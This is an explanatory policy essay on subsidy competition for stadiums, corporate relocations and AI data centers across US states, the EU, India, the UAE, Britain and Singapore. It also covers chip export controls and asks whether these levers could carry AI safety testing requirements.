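In April 2024, voters in Jackson County, Missouri, rejected a tax that would have helped keep the Kansas City Chiefs football team and the Royals baseball team. Two months later, Kansas legislators authorized bonds for new stadiums on their side of the state line, according to Hanna (2024). Missouri responded with its own stadium plan. The state's half of its truce with Kansas expired in August 2025, and the Kansas City, Missouri, council repealed the city's part in September, according to KCUR's *Kansas City, Missouri, pulls out of 'border war' truce* (2025).

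The Chiefs announced in December 2025 that they would move to Kansas. The Kansas Department of Commerce's *The Chiefs Move to Kansas* (2025) describes a $3 billion domed stadium, due to open in 2031, with 60 percent public financing. Part of the public share comes from bonds that the state will repay with new sales tax revenue from around the sites, and the rest comes from lottery and sports betting money.

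Kansas officials deny that the teams were ever part of the truce, while Kansas City's mayor, Quinton Lucas, calls the deal a violation, according to Johnson County Post's *Chiefs, Lockton deals signal crumbling of 'border war' truce*. The truce's text supports both readings because it limits every state-run discretionary incentive, but only for companies that qualify for the two states' main job programs, and it excludes "local services." There was no judge to settle the question.

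Lockton, an insurance broker, is moving about 1,500 jobs across the state line to Leawood, Kansas, and plans to add 500 more. Keegan puts Leawood's tax breaks for the move at about $125 million, while the Johnson County Post puts them at more than $150 million. Kelly says the truce is intact because the state does not pay companies to move existing jobs. Tuohey, in *The Border War Truce's Predictable (and Predicted) Problem*, replies that the Kansas order had a "glaring weakness" from the start.

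Wyandotte County, the stadium's host, sued Kansas in October 2026, arguing that the state had overstepped its authority in negotiating the deal. The county settled in November and gained a voting seat for its mayor on the stadium authority (Hawley-Bates, *Wyandotte County gives tax money to Chiefs stadium*, 2026). In return, it pledged some of its own sales tax, but only from the stadium and its immediate surroundings (Salina Post, *CHIEFS move into Kansas clears another hurdle*, 2026). A county can therefore win concessions after the state has made a deal, provided it still controls money sought for the project.

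### Why the truce left data centers out

At the signing, Kelly said the states would keep competing for new and relocating businesses, and data centers were mostly new business. Moving an office across the state line gained the region nothing, but a data center that would otherwise have gone to Texas brought in new tax revenue, so neither governor had much reason to stop bidding for them.

In April 2025, while the truce was still in force, Kansas passed a sales tax exemption for data centers. Missouri already had one (Husch Blackwell, *Kansas Enacts 20-Year Sales Tax Exemption for Data Centers*). An industry lobbyist told legislators that companies do not build the largest data centers in states that tax them (Carpenter 2025, *Kansas Legislature slips under the wire a sales tax break*). The head of Wyandotte County's development council said the county had lost projects for that reason.

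Kansas legislators joined the bidding but rejected the terms the industry first proposed. An early version of the bill would have exempted a $1 billion project from sales tax for 60 years. The final law exempts every qualifying project for 20 years. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Qualified Data Center Sales Tax Exemption; SB 98* (2025), it requires companies to invest $250 million, create 20 jobs and buy their power from the local utility for ten years. A company that breaches its agreement and does not fix the problem within 120 days may have to repay the tax.

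The law also requires approval from the Kansas Fusion Center Oversight Board, which can reject a project that threatens critical state infrastructure. Kansas gave a security body this veto even though it was worried about losing projects to its neighbors. The board doesn't assess what a data center's AI can do, but a legislature could use the same procedure for an AI safety review.

### A compact for every state

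An interstate compact is a contract between states that each state's legislature passes into law. After Amazon collected nearly $600 million in subsidies from Virginia for its second headquarters, legislators in several states began proposing a compact against corporate subsidies, according to Bloomberg Law. The American Economic Liberties Project's *What You Need to Know About the Interstate Compact* (2021) describes such a compact as a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state pays because the others do.

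By Kim's count in 2023, legislators in fifteen states had introduced such bills since 2019, and one state had passed one. New York's bill was still in committee in January 2024 (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A2594*, 2023).

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Agreement to Phase Out Corporate Incentives Compact Act* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would go much further than the truce. Once two states joined, they and their cities and counties could not give subsidies that selectively support one company or industry. The definition of a subsidy includes tax breaks for a class of ventures, so it would probably cover a sales tax exemption for data centers. Each state's attorney general would enforce the compact, and any taxpaying resident could go to court to make the attorney general act.

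Early members would take a risk, because they would have to stop subsidizing data centers while states like Texas could continue. According to Tax Notes (2020), Utah's version avoided this problem by taking effect only after all 50 states had joined. In practice it would never take effect, because a single state could block it. States like Alabama, which win factories through subsidies according to Slattery's estimates, have good reason to refuse. Tax Notes also reported uncertainty about whether Congress would have to consent, since a compact could affect foreign companies' trade with the United States. Michigan Capitol Confidential, whose publisher has drafted its own compact, calls the strategy speculative.

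Governments have agreed more easily on a single condition than on ending subsidies. In March 2026 President Trump, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers need. Nearly 200 others, including several governors, have since joined, according to States Newsroom. The pledge is voluntary, but it applies to the companies wherever they build, as a market-access rule would. A promise to test AI models could work the same way, without requiring any state to trust its neighbors.

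### How the European Union limits subsidies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can block subsidies by member governments. EU treaties generally ban "state aid," meaning public money or tax relief that favors particular companies and affects trade between members. A government that wants to give such aid must normally notify the Commission and wait for approval. If it gives aid without approval and the Commission finds the aid unlawful, the government must recover the money with interest, even if it would rather not. For eight years, Ireland resisted an order to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, until the EU's highest court ruled against it in 2024.

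The main exception for factories is aid to poorer regions. Where income per person is no more than 75 percent of the EU average, governments may cover part of a large company's investment, usually 30 to 50 percent. Parts of richer countries qualify at lower rates, and many areas do not qualify.

The share of a project's cost that aid can cover falls as projects grow. Governments can skip the notification for standard types of aid, but the full rate then applies only to roughly the first €50 million of a project and half the rate to about the next €50 million. Spending beyond that does not raise the limit. In a region with a 30 percent rate, the limit is therefore a little over €20 million, even for a project costing billions.

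For anything larger, the Commission asks what the company would have done without the money and limits the aid to the difference. In 2018 it let Slovakia give Jaguar Land Rover €125 million toward a €1.4 billion car plant, after concluding that the company would otherwise have built in Mexico. In the auction model, this is an official check on the runner-up, though it relies partly on the company's own documents. The Commission also normally refuses aid that would draw a project away from an equally poor or poorer region of the EU.

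It is hard to prove that these rules lower subsidies, because nobody can observe Europe without them. For a rough comparison, when the computer maker Dell moved production from Ireland to Łódź, Poland, in 2009, the Commission allowed €54.5 million in aid, less than a third of what North Carolina had offered for its Dell plant a few years earlier. Kenneth Thomas, a political scientist who has compared many such deals, argues that EU control keeps subsidies below American levels. But the rules did not stop Poland from subsidizing Dell's move out of Ireland.

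EU state aid rules also restrain members less when they compete with countries outside Europe. After the United States passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022, the Commission let members match foreign subsidy offers in some cases. In January 2024 it approved €902 million for a German battery plant planned by Northvolt, which had been considering the United States. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden the next year. Richer members use such exceptions more. In early 2023 Germany accounted for about half of the aid approved under the EU's crisis rules.

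State aid rules have had little visible effect on data centers. The Commission does not seem to have blocked any major commercial data center subsidy, although governments may simply not propose aid they expect it to reject. The main American incentive is a sales tax exemption, but companies in Europe can normally reclaim value-added tax on servers, so governments there have no such exemption to attach conditions to. Sweden gave Facebook about 100 million kronor, roughly $15 million, toward a data center in Luleå, and later cut the electricity tax for data centers by about 97 percent. It ended that tax break in 2023.

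### What countries offer for AI compute

No body like the European Commission polices subsidies between India, the Gulf states and Britain. Their offers take different forms, partly because each country lacks different things.

India's budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from serving customers worldwide through data centers in India. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Indian states also compete with each other, as American states do. When Google chose Andhra Pradesh for a $15 billion AI hub in 2025, a minister in neighboring Karnataka complained that Andhra Pradesh had offered subsidies worth 220 billion rupees, about $2.5 billion.

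The United Arab Emirates competes for AI data centers mainly by offering energy, land and state-backed capital. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the government, is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI and its partners.

Electricity in Britain is expensive and grid connections are slow, so the government has set up "AI Growth Zones" with faster planning and connections. In November 2025 it promised data centers in these zones electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour from 2027, with the largest discounts in Scotland. At the full discount, a one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would save about £210 million. The European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund in 2025 to help build up to five "AI gigafactories," each with around 100,000 advanced chips.

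A national government has more reason than a county to ask for safety testing, but these offers come with commercial terms, such as India's reseller rule, and don't call for tests of AI models. Britain handles model safety separately through its AI Security Institute, and the EU does so through the AI Act.

### Where the capacity went after three moratoria

American moratoria are too recent to show where refused projects go. Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin began restricting data centers between 2019 and 2022.

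| Place | Restriction | Terms for new sites afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Pause on new data centers from 2019 to 2022 | Competitive call with limits on energy waste and a test of economic value |
| Amsterdam | One-year pause from July 2019 | Cap on growth to 2030, designated areas, strict energy efficiency |
| Dublin | Grid operator in effect stopped new connections from about 2022 | From December 2025, national rules require sites to bring their own power capacity and use mostly new renewable energy |

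Singapore is the best test because the Malaysian state of Johor, a much cheaper site, lies across a narrow strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1.3 gigawatts, counting sites under construction or in planning, according to the research firm DC Byte. Singapore had taken decades to build 1.4 gigawatts, and in three years it had in effect gained a second market next door.

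Singapore's pause probably caused a large part of that growth, because developers serving Singapore had few alternatives so close to their customers. But Johor also has cheaper land and power, demand for AI was rising everywhere, and Chinese companies wanted sites outside China. The 1.3 gigawatts is therefore an upper limit on displacement to Johor, and much of it was only planned in 2024.

Singapore reopened to new data centers in 2022 by inviting companies to compete for a small amount of capacity. The government judged proposals on their efficiency, their economic value and how they would strengthen the country's international connections. Sites could use no more than 30 units of electricity on cooling and other needs for every 100 that reached the computers. In July 2023 the government chose Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a group made up of AirTrunk and ByteDance, and gave them about 80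 megawatts, or 6 percent of Singapore's existing capacity. A second call, in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts and required half of each site's power to come from green sources.

Companies accepted these terms because Singapore has undersea cables, banks and customers that Johor cannot copy. In the auction model, a place with a large winning margin can ration a scarce site, as Singapore did. Its conditions concerned the community rather than AI safety. Places that receive displaced projects can also tighten their terms, as Johor later did. In 2024 it set up a committee to vet data centers, which turned down nearly 30 percent of applications in its first months over water and energy use.

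Evidence from the European cities is weaker. Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity use rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, because sites that already had connection agreements kept growing. Some developers tried to get around the Dublin limit by applying for gas connections to generate their own power. In the Netherlands, Meta gave up plans for a large data center at Zeewolde in 2022 after national politicians turned against it. Meta had announced a new data center in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, that spring, but companies plan such sites well in advance, so the timing doesn't prove that the Spanish site replaced Zeewolde.

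### Security terms attached to American chips

The United States can set terms for data centers in other countries because it controls the export of the chips they need. Its rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, since TSMC uses American technology. A Gulf state that refuses the terms has no equally good supplier. China's Huawei makes AI chips, but they are less capable and in short supply.

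Microsoft's 2024 investment of $1.5 billion in G42 is the best-documented early case. The two companies signed an assurance agreement on security and the responsible use of AI, which was developed with the American and Emirati governments. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements.

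These terms are mainly meant to keep the chips and computing power away from China. A standing approval that the Commerce Department created for foreign data centers in 2024 is an example of what the government can ask for. Applicants had to describe their customers and their physical and network security and accept inspections, but the requirements did not include testing whether a model is dangerous.

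The Biden administration tried to go further in January 2025. Its "AI diffusion" rule would have limited how many chips most countries could buy and, for the first time, required a license to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with countries it treated as second-tier. Supplying countries also compete, and a government that fears losing customers to Huawei has a reason to ask less of buyers. Even so, the Gulf approvals later that year kept their security terms.

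Control over chips does not give control over everyone who uses them. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips. The next month Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, but this does not stop anyone from renting them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as well.

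An export license could in principle require an operator to report large training runs or admit evaluators, and the Gulf approvals suggest that buyers would accept substantial conditions to get the chips. But a license applies only to chips that go abroad, and most known AI compute is in the United States.
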